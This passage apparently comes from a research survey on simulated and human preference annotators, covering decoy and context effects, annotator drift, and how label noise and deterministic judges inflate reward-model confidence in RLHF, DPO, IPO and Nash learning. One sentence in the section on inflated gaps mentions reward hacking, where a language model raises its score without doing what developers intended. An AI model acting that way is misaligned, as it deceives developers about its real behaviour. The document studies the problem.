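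A model can also have about as many orderings as people do without having the same ones. The main human ordering protects children and pregnant women, while the next largest protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which resembles the main human one (rank correlation 0.68), so it leaves out the minority view. Gemma 3 12B has nearly two orderings, but they match neither of these human ones. If Gemma 3 12B replaced human annotators, it would reproduce some of their inconsistency but not the disagreement that causes it.

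Because the city task has only one correct answer, it shows that a model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its orderings (combined weight 41%) and 41st in its main one. The model apparently had conflicting information about Denver and used different parts of it on different occasions. Similar conflicts could contribute to the apparent variety in a model's opinions on moral questions.

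The mixture also leaves some of the intransitivity unexplained. Gemma 4 31B had a significant shortfall on the Moral Machine under every prompt and order, with a median excess over noise of 0.033. Yet the fitted mixture gave it only one ordering, and a single ordering with guessing always satisfies the strong form. The same mismatch occurs for Gemma 3 12B on half-lives. These cases must involve something other than switching between rankings, such as noise correlated between items or criteria that change with the pair.

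The mixture usually predicted new pairs better than the Bradley-Terry model. Its advantage, in tests that withheld all the choices on a fifth of the pairs, was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Its estimates of the number of orderings are less reliable. The mixture allows at most five, so the estimate of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 is close to the limit, and in simulations the fitting procedure became less accurate when the true number was five. The fit for Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine did not converge properly. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like extra orderings, and that they have not yet checked the orderings against the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

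## Context effects and drift

A judge can also appear to have several rankings when its preferences depend on the circumstances of each choice. Psychologists have mostly studied these context effects by adding a third option to a choice between two.

### The attraction and compromise effects

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) gives the example of hiring a nurse when two kinds of experience are equally important. Candidate A has 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, while candidate B has 6 and 3. The attraction effect occurs when adding candidate C, with 2 and 5, raises the share of choices that go to A. C is worse than A on both counts but better than B on patient care. The compromise effect occurs when adding a more extreme candidate, with 1 and 8, raises A's share because A is now in the middle.

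Neither effect can occur if recruiters score each candidate without regard to the others and then hire the one with the highest score, even if the scores vary at random. Whenever A has the highest of three scores, A would also be chosen over B alone, so adding a third candidate can make recruiters choose A less often, but never more often. Economists call this property regularity, and *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that it prevents random utility models from producing an attraction effect.

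The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options is stricter. It makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to exp(s), where s is the option's score, so the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is available. If A and B have equal scores and C's score is 1.4 lower, adding C lowers the chance of choosing each of them from 50% to about 44%.

Recruiters who compare candidates attribute by attribute can produce the attraction effect. In a simplified version of an argument in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a candidate gets one point for every rival they beat on each kind of experience. A and B start with one point each. After C applies, A has three points (two for patient care and one for decision-making) and B has two, both for decision-making. If the candidate with 1 and 8 applied instead of C, all three would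 have two points, so this rule does not explain the compromise effect.

### How context enters a choice between two responses

Annotators usually compare only two AI responses at a time, so there is no third option to act as a decoy. Context can still affect their choice through the instructions, the interface, the pairs they judged earlier and the rival response. For instance, a worked example in one response draws attention to the lack of one in the other.

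Suppose the score gap is a weighted sum of two differences. A leads by 2 on accuracy and B leads by 1.5 on brevity. If both weights are 1, the gap is 0.5 in A's favour, and A wins 62% of the time. If the previous few responses were long-winded and the weight on brevity rises to 1.5, the gap becomes −0.25 and A wins 44% of the time.

A change in general leniency has no such effect, because it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. An annotator who becomes stricter will give fewer high ratings but may choose the same winners. This limits what we can learn from most studies of context and drift, because they use labels for single items.

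A simulated annotator can differ from people by showing no context effect, an effect of the wrong size or direction, or the right effect for a different reason. Comparing choices alone may not reveal the third difference, and the simulation could then fail on new kinds of pairs.

### Early decoy studies of models

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how a decoy changed the share of choices for the product that dominated it. When the decoy was meant to favour the more expensive product, that product's share fell by 15 percentage points for the original GPT-3 and rose by 24 for Mistral-Instruct. For Flan-T5, the expensive product's share fell by 18 points when the decoy was meant to favour it, and the cheaper product's share rose by 20 when the decoy was meant to favour that one. The Flan-T5 results look more like a general shift towards the cheaper product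 than an attraction effect.

Valkanova and Yordanov found a more consistent decoy effect when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. They averaged over every order of the candidates to remove position bias. The decoy raised the target candidate's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and raised it significantly for five with GPT-4. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect.

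Both studies compared models with a pattern known from human experiments, but neither tested people on the same questions. They show that some older models had an attraction effect, but not that it was the same size as in people.

### The same choices for people and their digital twins

In one part of their digital-twin project, Peng and colleagues directly compared 501 people with their twins, using new descriptions of printers, televisions and telephone plans. Each option had a price and quality features. Each person and twin completed one trial with two options, one with a decoy added to test the attraction effect, and one with an option added to test the compromise effect. The order of the trials and the product in each one varied.

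A related study tested default effects on 600 people and their twins. The context came from the interface, which preselected one of two answers in a task about green energy and another about registering as an organ donor. The table gives the estimated effects in log-odds, with positive numbers in the direction that earlier research predicts.

| Effect | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 | −0.24 (not significant) |
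| Compromise | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.54 |
| Default, green energy | 0.50 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Default, organ donation | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.92 |

The attraction effect in people is modest. Someone evenly divided between the two original options would choose the target roughly 60% of the time once a decoy was added. The twins did not show the effect, but they also chose the target far more often than people did across all trials, by 2.84 in log-odds. If people chose it half the time, the twins would choose it about 94% of the time, which leaves little room for a decoy to raise that share.

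The twins' strong preference for the target also makes their accuracy hard to interpret. They predicted the matching person's choice 55% to 59% of the time, which is better than random guessing among three options. But a twin that always picked the target, using no information about the person, would be right whenever that person picked it too.

In the compromise trials, the twins chose the target less often than expected. This is compatible with fixed scores, because a new option can take choices from the target. People showed no compromise effect on average, but those who spent more time on their choices did. A simulator that matched only the human average would miss this difference between careful and hurried annotators.

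The twins' default effects also differed from people's. The twins showed almost no default effect on green energy, where people showed a clear one, and a large effect on organ donation, where people showed none. When the form registered them as donors by default, 88% of twins stayed registered, compared with 61% of people. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins reproduced the published organ-donation result because that task used the original wording of a famous experiment. If so, the effect would have come from recall rather than from the default itself. However, the green-energy task also came from a published study and differed from it mainly in the company names, so this explanation holds only if the model's recall depends heavily on wording or on how well known a study is.

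Older experiments gave mixed results too. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset behind these twins, an irrelevant number influenced the twins' estimates of the tallest redwood's height, as it does people's. But the twins reversed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of money already spent.

### Judges that read all the options together

Whether a model can show a context effect depends partly on how it processes the options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this on classification, where a model picks the right label for a text. The study measured how far one added label shifted the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival.

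The typical shift was 0.01 to 0.03 for a model that scores each label separately, and 0.70 to 1.10 for one that reads the whole list of labels in its prompt. A shift of 1 would move an even chance to 73%. For Jev, a commercial model built to return a probability for each option, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52.

These shifts differed from the human attraction effect, in which a decoy draws choices toward the option it resembles. When the added label resembled the wrong answer, Jev's odds moved away from that answer by 0.10. This is a similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. People show similarity effects too. The analogy with decoys is loose, because a label can resemble another without being worse on every attribute.

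Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label nearly eliminated the shifts but reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Developers of model judges may face a similar trade-off. Scoring each response alone rules out effects of the rival response, including those that humans also show, but prevents the judge from making useful comparisons.

### Human-like choices without human-like weights

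*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models against a theory of why context affects people's choices. According to the theory, shoppers first decide what kind of purchase they are making. They may treat jam as a luxury in a farm shop and focus more on quality, but in a convenience store they may treat it as a staple and focus more on price.

The models chose between standard and premium versions of 100 kinds of product. A short piece of context suggested either a treat or a routine purchase, for example by mentioning a recent reward. All 12 models chose the premium version more often in the treat context, on average more than twice as often. The theory and earlier research on humans predict an effect in this direction.

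Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov then varied the prices and descriptions to estimate how strongly each affected ten of the models. The treat context should make a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and context, close to the 25% expected if each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall. In another 62%, only one of the two changes occurred.

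The study therefore supports the third possibility, that models make human-like choices for a different reason than people do. Such a simulator could match people on the original products but fail when the price gap changes. This conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because the study did not ask people the same questions.

Context effects were larger on average in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash than in the smaller Qwen 3 32B, so more capable models were not consistently less sensitive to context. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effects. Context had the most influence when a model was least certain without it, so it probably matters most on close pairs, as position bias does.

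### Changing the instructions and layout

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on the same 3,000 tweets. The human data came from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), in which annotators labelled offensive language and hate speech under five versions of the task. Seven models labelled the tweets under 12 versions, which differed in whether they asked about offensive language and hate speech together, whether they grouped the tweets and whether they requested a confidence score.

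| Standard deviation across task versions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets labelled offensive | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Share of tweets labelled hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The model figures cover only the six versions without a confidence score, because no human version had one. This makes the comparison fairer, but the human and model versions still differed in other ways, so the larger spread among models could partly reflect larger changes to the task.

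Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Adjusting a model's labels by the human effect would therefore make the mismatch worse. This result concerns labels for single tweets and may not carry over to pairwise choices.

When Reiter and colleagues repeated the same version of a prompt, the models' chance-corrected agreement with themselves was 0.91. It fell to 0.76 when they changed the version, a drop that repeating the same prompt would not have exposed. Judges in SAGE were more consistent with a fixed rubric, which removes variation in the instructions but doesn't show whether another reasonable rubric would give the same labels.

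### Drift in human annotators

Hidden repeats can reveal drift as well as noise. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged uses of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator kept the original label on 61 of the repeats, and the other on 67.

One annotator's labels were stable over most of the task. The other called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this looks like a change between sittings rather than growing tiredness. But the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, which could have influenced the annotator. Two of this annotator's repeated items moved into the "annoying" category and none moved out, which is too few to confirm a lasting change of standards.

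Agreement changed more in a longer project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three Setswana speakers label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets over ten weeks. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The annotators mostly disagreed about whether tweets were negative or neutral. Tweet length hardly affected agreement, so harder tweets are a less likely explanation for the drop.

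Agreement was 0.98 when all three annotators labelled a tweet within one minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. This could be because annotators who label the same tweet weeks apart apply different standards. But the annotators also finished the early batches closer together, so the effect of time between labels is hard to separate from the effect of progress through the project. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that annotators sometimes worked together, although the procedure required independent labels.

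The evidence for fatigue is weaker. Annotators' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the main speed-up came well before agreement dropped. The average run of identical labels rose from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But independent labels in the dataset's final proportions would produce an average run of about 1.6, so a modest change in how often annotators used each label could explain much of the increase.

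Ratings can also drift from one item to the next. An annotator who contributed to *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving a text a lower subjectivity score after several highly subjective ones. This is a contrast effect, in which annotators judge an item against the ones they saw before it. The report is only one person's impression, but an experiment on search results by Scholer and colleagues also found a contrast effect, with assessors who first saw documents of low relevance giving higher ratings to the documents that followed.

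### What model judges carry over from earlier items

A model judge can show sequence effects like these only if its prompt includes earlier items, as in a batch or a running history. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, 2024) tested whether batches produce in models the contrast effect that Scholer and colleagues found in people.

One study placed either highly relevant or irrelevant documents before a set of moderately relevant ones. With four documents in each group, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models all tended to score the moderately relevant documents lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. The difference was significant for GPT-4 on nine of ten topics. But with eight documents in each group, the larger Llama 2 model showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

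This is the closest of these comparisons to human sequence effects, but it shows only that the effects in people and models run in the same direction. The people and models judged different documents under different conditions, and all four models are old. Documents were also scored one at a time, so part of the effect could be a change in leniency that would cancel out in a pairwise comparison.

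Earlier items can also shift later choices towards them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov put eight shopping problems before a neutral one, without any answers for the model to copy. On average, seven open models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight problems had a routine-purchase context, and 74% of the time when all eight suggested a treat. Because the models were choosing between two options, a change in leniency cannot explain the shift.

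Earlier scores in a judge's history also affect the scores it gives. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges gave lower scores when they had information about a previous evaluation. Reiter and colleagues found that presenting tweets in batches of six lowered the share that models labeled offensive by 5.9 points on average. The share labeled hate speech rose in three models and fell in four.

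These effects do not occur in every system that accepts several questions at once. Rajput and colleagues sent Jev up to 128 unrelated questions alongside the main one, and its average probability changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Jev apparently keeps the questions separate, while the language models in the other experiments read earlier items as part of one prompt. Batching questions therefore may not simulate a tired or primed annotator.

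Persona prompts change the strength of carry-over but do not make it predictable. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the document experiment with ten simulated personalities. A persona high in openness reduced the effect in all eight set-ups with Llama 3 70B but in only two of eight with GPT-3.5. They aimed to reduce the bias rather than match it to people's, and had no human comparison group, so their results do not show that a persona described as open-minded drifts like an open-minded person.

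### Changes between model versions

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) counts five releases of Anthropic's Opus model between February and September 2026, so a long labelling project could easily span several versions of a model judge.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how five such updates affected essay scoring. Severity changed in all five, and agreement with human scores clearly changed in four. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell from 4.5 to 4.6. A uniform change in severity would cancel out in pairwise comparisons, but a change in agreement suggests that the judge also ranked some essays differently.

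A model update can substantially change which items are selected. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Random selection would have changed about 70%. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so much of the turnover probably came from these ties. Human annotators can also become less discriminating, but usually not this much or this abruptly.

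A judge can also lose agreement with people when users' requests change, even if its model and prompt stay the same (*PromptOps*, 2026). The judge's standards stay fixed in that case, while human annotators might adapt theirs, so recalibrating the judge corrects a different problem from human drift.

Researchers can retest a judge on a fixed set of items with known human labels as one way to tell whether the judge or the material has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses this method to detect changes in a judge. If the answers on the fixed items change beyond ordinary noise, the judge has changed. New material is the more likely cause when only the answers on new items change.

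The same method could compare drift in people and simulated annotators, but none of these studies gave both groups the same long series of comparisons, so their results don't allow a like-for-like comparison. A direct test would repeat some pairs at the beginning, middle and end of a session, and again on later days, for people and for simulated annotators with and without a history. Using pairs would also separate a real change in preferences from a change in leniency.

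## How label noise sets a reward model's confidence

Noise, disagreement, cycles and drift all appear in a reward model's training data as a list of winners and losers. The difference between the scores the model gives two responses depends on how consistently one of them, or responses like it, won.

### From choice rates to score gaps

Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability p, and the reward model scores A higher than B by d. It therefore predicts that A wins with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Training minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. The expected loss on this pair is

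L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. Training raises d while the predicted probability is below p and lowers it when the prediction is above p, so the best gap is

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If people split 65 to 35 in favour of A, the best gap is 0.62. If a synthetic judge always picks the majority side, p = 1 and the slope is negative at every d, so a larger gap always fits the labels better. The gap grows more slowly as the prediction nears certainty. If plain gradient descent could adjust this one gap freely, the gap would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long would add about 2.3 to it.

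Suppose people choose A over B 65% of the time, but training stops at a reward gap of 4.6, where the model predicts that A wins 99% of the time. Its expected log loss on human choices is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 4.61, or about 1.62. A calibrated model, which predicts 65%, has a loss of 0.65. A model that gives every pair 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the overconfident model does worse than guessing even though it ranks the two responses correctly.

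The result also holds for other strictly proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only when a judge reports the true probability. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers all such rules. Under any of them, a judge that reports 0 or 1 does worse than one that reports the true split if people disagree on some pairs. With squared error, for instance, the expected penalty on this pair is 0.35 for a certain answer and 0.23 for an answer of 65%.

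### When gaps grow in practice

The derivation assumes many labels per pair, but most preference datasets have only one. The observed choice rate is then 0 or 1, even if the label came from a person. A few more labels do not solve the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a true rate of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample. If people choose response A at that rate, three labels would all favour A 51% of the time. A reward model with enough capacity to memorise its training set could therefore become overconfident on human labels too.

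Inconsistent human labels limit a reward model's confidence when it has to treat similar pairs alike. If the politer response won in 65 of 100 similar pairs, no single weight on politeness could fit every label, and the best fit would be a reward gap of about 0.62. If a synthetic judge chose the politer response all 100 times, the labels would put no limit on the gap.

A reward model's confidence should depend on how well it can predict the judge's choices from the text, not on whether the judge repeats itself. Suppose a judge never changes its answer, but the reward model's learned features predict only 80% of the judge's choices. If those choices are equally predictable on every pair, the best reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

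Position bias can also keep gaps small. On close pairs, a greedy judge's choice may depend only on the order of the responses. The reward model's input does not include the order, so if the developer randomises it, the best gap on those pairs is zero. On clearer pairs, the gap can keep growing.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that when choice rates are 0 or 1, reward models in practice end up underfitted, because regularisation keeps the scores finite. Early stopping can have a similar effect. Neither calibrates the model, because the final gap between two responses' scores then depends on the regularisation strength or the stopping point rather than on how people's preferences are split. A model can still learn the correct order from noiseless labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) observes that a probabilistic choice model can fit deterministic preferences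 by scaling up the reward.

Large gaps are also harder to estimate. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, converting a predicted probability p to a gap divides any error by roughly p(1 − p). Mistaking 65% for 64% changes the gap by 0.04, while mistaking 99% for 98% changes it by 0.70. They therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. A judge that always picks the majority side loses the most information on these pairs.

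### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model whose underfitting could protect the language model. Its implied score gap is the penalty strength τ times the change in the log-odds between the two responses since the start of training. If A always wins, the loss keeps falling as this change grows, so training pushes B's probability towards zero, however large τ is.

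Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three possible responses and one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged on the top response at every penalty strength they tried. In a related test, one response never won a comparison, and DPO pushed its probability to zero. Real datasets contain many such responses, because most responses appear in only one comparison.

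They trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. If A always beats B and the starting model finds them equally likely, IPO gives A a probability of σ(0.5/τ). This is 99% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, so a stronger penalty again keeps the model closer to its starting point.

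In practice, IPO trains the change in log-odds for each labelled pair towards a fixed target of 1/(2τ). This limits the damage from a constant judge but does not recover how divided people were. When labels split 65 to 35, the opposing targets average out to a change of 0.15/τ. With a constant judge, the change is 0.5/τ whether people were almost evenly divided or unanimous. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) similarly criticises a uniform target for strengthening the training signal on close pairs and weakening it on clear ones.

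A fixed target can also be too small to change a ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target has to exceed any preference the starting model has for the losing response. If the starting model makes the loser 20 times as likely as the winner, the loser has a log-odds lead of about 3. Meeting a target of 1 exactly reduces that lead to 2, which still leaves the loser about seven times as likely.

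### Where inflated gaps matter

Inflated gaps are harmless in best-of-n selection, where the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt, because only the order matters.

Exaggerated reward gaps are harmful when training includes a penalty. Rewards then affect the best attainable model only through the ratio r(y)/τ, where τ is the penalty's weight, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing τ by c. Suppose the starting model finds A and B equally likely and τ = 1. With a reward gap of 0.62, the best attainable model chooses A 65% of the time, which matches the human split. With a gap of 4.6, it chooses A 99% of the time, the same result as keeping the correct gap and cutting τ to 0.13.

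A judge that always picks the majority side makes a 65 to 35 pair look the same as a 95 to 5 pair, although their correct gaps are 0.62 and 2.94. No single τ can restore both, because raising τ shrinks every gap by the same factor.

Some training methods remove the reward's overall scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The usual version then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any common factor c. This division also gives a group with nearly equal rewards as strong a signal as a group with large differences. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) leaves out the division so that the size of its reward affects training.

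Inflated gaps also distort averages over prompts. Suppose a new model's answer leads the old model's by 6 points on one prompt, where the judge was certain, and trails by 0.6 on nine others. The average favours the new model, which is worse on nine prompts out of ten. (Averaging raw scores has a further problem, because Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only within one prompt.)

One remedy replaces each response's score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *InfAlign* that this reduces reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without doing what the developer intended. They call the method reward calibration, but it does not match probabilities to human choices. The new score depends only on the order of the responses, so scores can spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 whether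 the responses differ in quality a little or a lot.

An ensemble averages several reward models, so one overconfident member can outweigh the rest. If two calibrated members score A 0.62 below B and a third scores A 4.6 above B, the average gap is 1.12 in A's favour, and the ensemble predicts that A wins 75% of the time. If the third member had scored A only 0.62 above B, the ensemble would have favoured B.

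Deciding when to ask a person goes wrong in a similar way. A developer might send a pair to a human annotator whenever the model gives the predicted winner less than an 80% chance. The developer would send the 65 to 35 pair if the model were calibrated, but not if it predicted 99%, so people would never see one of the pairs that most needs their judgment. Using the judge's own confidence instead may not help, because it tends to be well above the judge's accuracy, according to *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

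Calibration can also fail when the language model's outputs change during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge that estimated the probability that a mathematics answer was correct, and adjusted its estimates with a two-parameter correction fitted to 1,024 labelled answers. On answers produced during training, its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model that used ordinary token probabilities. But when training used only problems that the starting model mostly failed, the better-calibrated judge's average estimate was 28%, while only 17% of the answers were correct. The experiment measured correctness, so it doesn't show how well either judge predicts preferences on which people disagree.

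### Ways of putting noise back

The simplest way to limit a reward model's confidence is to flip some labels at random. If a judge's labels are deterministic and a quarter of them are flipped, as in AlpacaFarm's noise step, the best gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, for every pair. On the 65 to 35 pair, this gives an expected log loss of 0.67, close to the calibrated model's 0.65. But the gap is also 1.10 when people split 51 to 49, where the correct gap is 0.04, and when they split 95 to 5, where it is 2.94. Uniform flips therefore prevent extreme confidence, but the reward model can't learn from them which pairs are close.

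If the judge's choices already vary, flips reduce the gap further. If a judge reproduced the human rate of 65%, flipping 25% of its labels would leave A preferred in only 57.5% of them, for a gap of 0.30. A designer should therefore measure how much the labels vary before adding noise.

The chance of a flip can instead depend on how close the two responses' scores are. In Sun and colleagues' model, an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability σ(β × gap), where β is the annotator's reliability and the gap is the difference between the scores. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 2, about 78% of labels are correct, close to the 75% under AlpacaFarm's flips. Unlike AlpacaFarm's flips, though, these errors are more frequent on close pairs. The annotator is wrong 40% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 2% at a gap of 2.

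The Bradley-Terry model assumes that label noise depends on the score gap between two responses, so a reward model can learn this kind of noise correctly. But the simulator needs a score gap to set the flip rate, and that gap usually comes from a judge model. If the judge gives a large gap to a pair that people disagree about, the simulator will flip that pair's label too rarely.

A soft label replaces p in the loss with the recorded share of votes, so a single example labelled 0.65 gives the model a target reward gap of 0.62. With winner-only labels, the model can learn the split only from many similar pairs. The accuracy of a soft label depends on the votes behind it. Li and colleagues took ten votes per pair from Gemini-2.5-Flash, each with a randomly chosen persona, because few datasets have enough human labels. They then tested how well smaller judges predicted these shares.

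Gemma-2-9B's ordinary token probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.116 against a simulated panel. Dividing its logits by a single fitted temperature reduced this to 0.084, and the best fine-tuned version reached 0.076, so most of the improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence. Counting sampled verdicts gave larger errors than the token probabilities did, 0.125 with ten samples and 0.122 with thirty. Because the panel was simulated, a judge could match it perfectly and still be overconfident about people.

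A mixture of annotators can produce lasting disagreement, and also a realistic overall split if the panel divides in the right proportions. If 65% of a panel always choose A and the rest always choose B, the fitted reward gap is 0.62. If personas instead split 90 to 10 on that pair, the fitted gap is 2.20, and adding more personas makes this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

The most explicit set of simulated noise comes from research on robots. In Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a simulated teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot walking or handling objects. The teachers all start from one true reward for each clip, and each differs from a perfect teacher in one respect:

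- Stoc chooses with Bradley-Terry noise at β = 1.
- Mistake flips 10% of its choices at random.
- Equal gives each clip half a vote when their rewards are close.
- Skip declines to answer when neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of each clip.

Two learning algorithms often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, they did better with Equal and Skip than with perfect labels. Random errors thus hurt learning even when they make the choices look more human, because a learner with few labels can mistake them for information. A tie does not mislead the learner in this way. These were small control tasks, and the effect on language-model training may differ.

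None of these teachers has circular preferences, apart from any cycles caused by Stoc's and Mistake's random errors. Even Myopic assigns each clip one score, so its choices are transitive. The table compares what each scheme can add, assuming that each underlying annotator ranks responses by a single score.

| Method | Changes on repetition | Lasting disagreement | Cycles beyond random error |
|---|---|---|---|
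| Uniform flips | Yes, at one rate for all pairs | No | No |
| Flips that depend on closeness | Yes, mostly on close pairs | No | No |
| Soft labels | Not separable from disagreement | Not separable from noise | Yes, if votes on each pair show one |
| Mixture of annotators | Only if each annotator also varies | Yes | Yes, from pooled rankings |
| B-Pref teachers | Yes, for Stoc and Mistake | No | No |

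None of these methods produces position bias, context effects or drift by default. A designer could add a constant in favour of the first response, let earlier items change the weight on brevity, or shift the weights slowly over a session. The designer would need human measurements to set the size of each effect.

### Preference models that allow cycles

Even perfectly human labels would not help a scalar reward model, which gives each response one number, to learn a cycle. The score gaps around any loop add up to zero:

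(sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA) = 0.

In the earlier cycle, where each response beat the next 60% of the time, the three log-odds add up to 1.22 instead, and the best-fitting scores are all equal. The scores would also be equal if the judge made the same three circular choices every time. Here too, a deterministic judge does not produce large gaps between scores, because a scalar model can fit a cycle only as noise.

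A general preference model avoids this restriction by giving each response a vector, a list of several numbers, instead of a single score. In the version by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the simplest vector has two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds that A beats B are

uA · vB − vA · uB.

If the vectors are drawn as arrows from a common centre, A beats B when B's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows of length 1, spaced a third of a turn apart, therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the model has no built-in position bias. If every v equals 1, the formula reduces to uA − uB, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

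With enough dimensions, such vectors can represent any set of pairwise log-odds. Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with cycles. In one, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. The method can therefore learn cycles that researchers put in, but this result doesn't show that ordinary preference data contain many.

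On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. The extra dimensions could have helped for reasons unrelated to cycles.

If each response is an arrow in a single plane, no arrow can represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle, because no half-turn contains all three of their arrows. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is still some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member. The paper's model adds an ordinary score to the vector term, so a clearly better response can have a high score. The gain on RewardBench 2 was 1.23% with a small base model.

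A preference model that can represent cycles can still be overconfident. If a judge makes the same circular choices every time (A over B, B over C, C over A), a scalar model trained on them predicts 50% for each pair, while a general preference model can approach 100%. If people made those choices only 60% of the time, the general preference model would be more overconfident than the scalar model.

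If preferences form cycles, there may be no best response to train towards. Nash learning instead looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetrical three-way cycle, this mixture gives each response a third of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) does this with a preference model that takes both responses as input, so it does not have to score each one separately.

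They give an example with three groups of people. The first always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash solution gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward would choose response 1 every time, because its score is slightly higher than the other two.

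That contrast depends on maximising the reward without a penalty. The largest score gap in this example is only about 0.07, so with τ = 1 and a starting model that assigns all three responses equal probability, a calibrated reward model would also produce an almost even mixture. Nash learning doesn't preserve every kind of disagreement either. If people split 65 to 35 between two responses, the Nash solution without a penalty always gives the majority's choice.

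Munos and colleagues suggest starting the preference model from a prompted language model's comparisons and then refining it on human data. Without that refinement, the preference model would learn the language model's preference cycles instead of people's, including any caused by how the language model processed the two responses.

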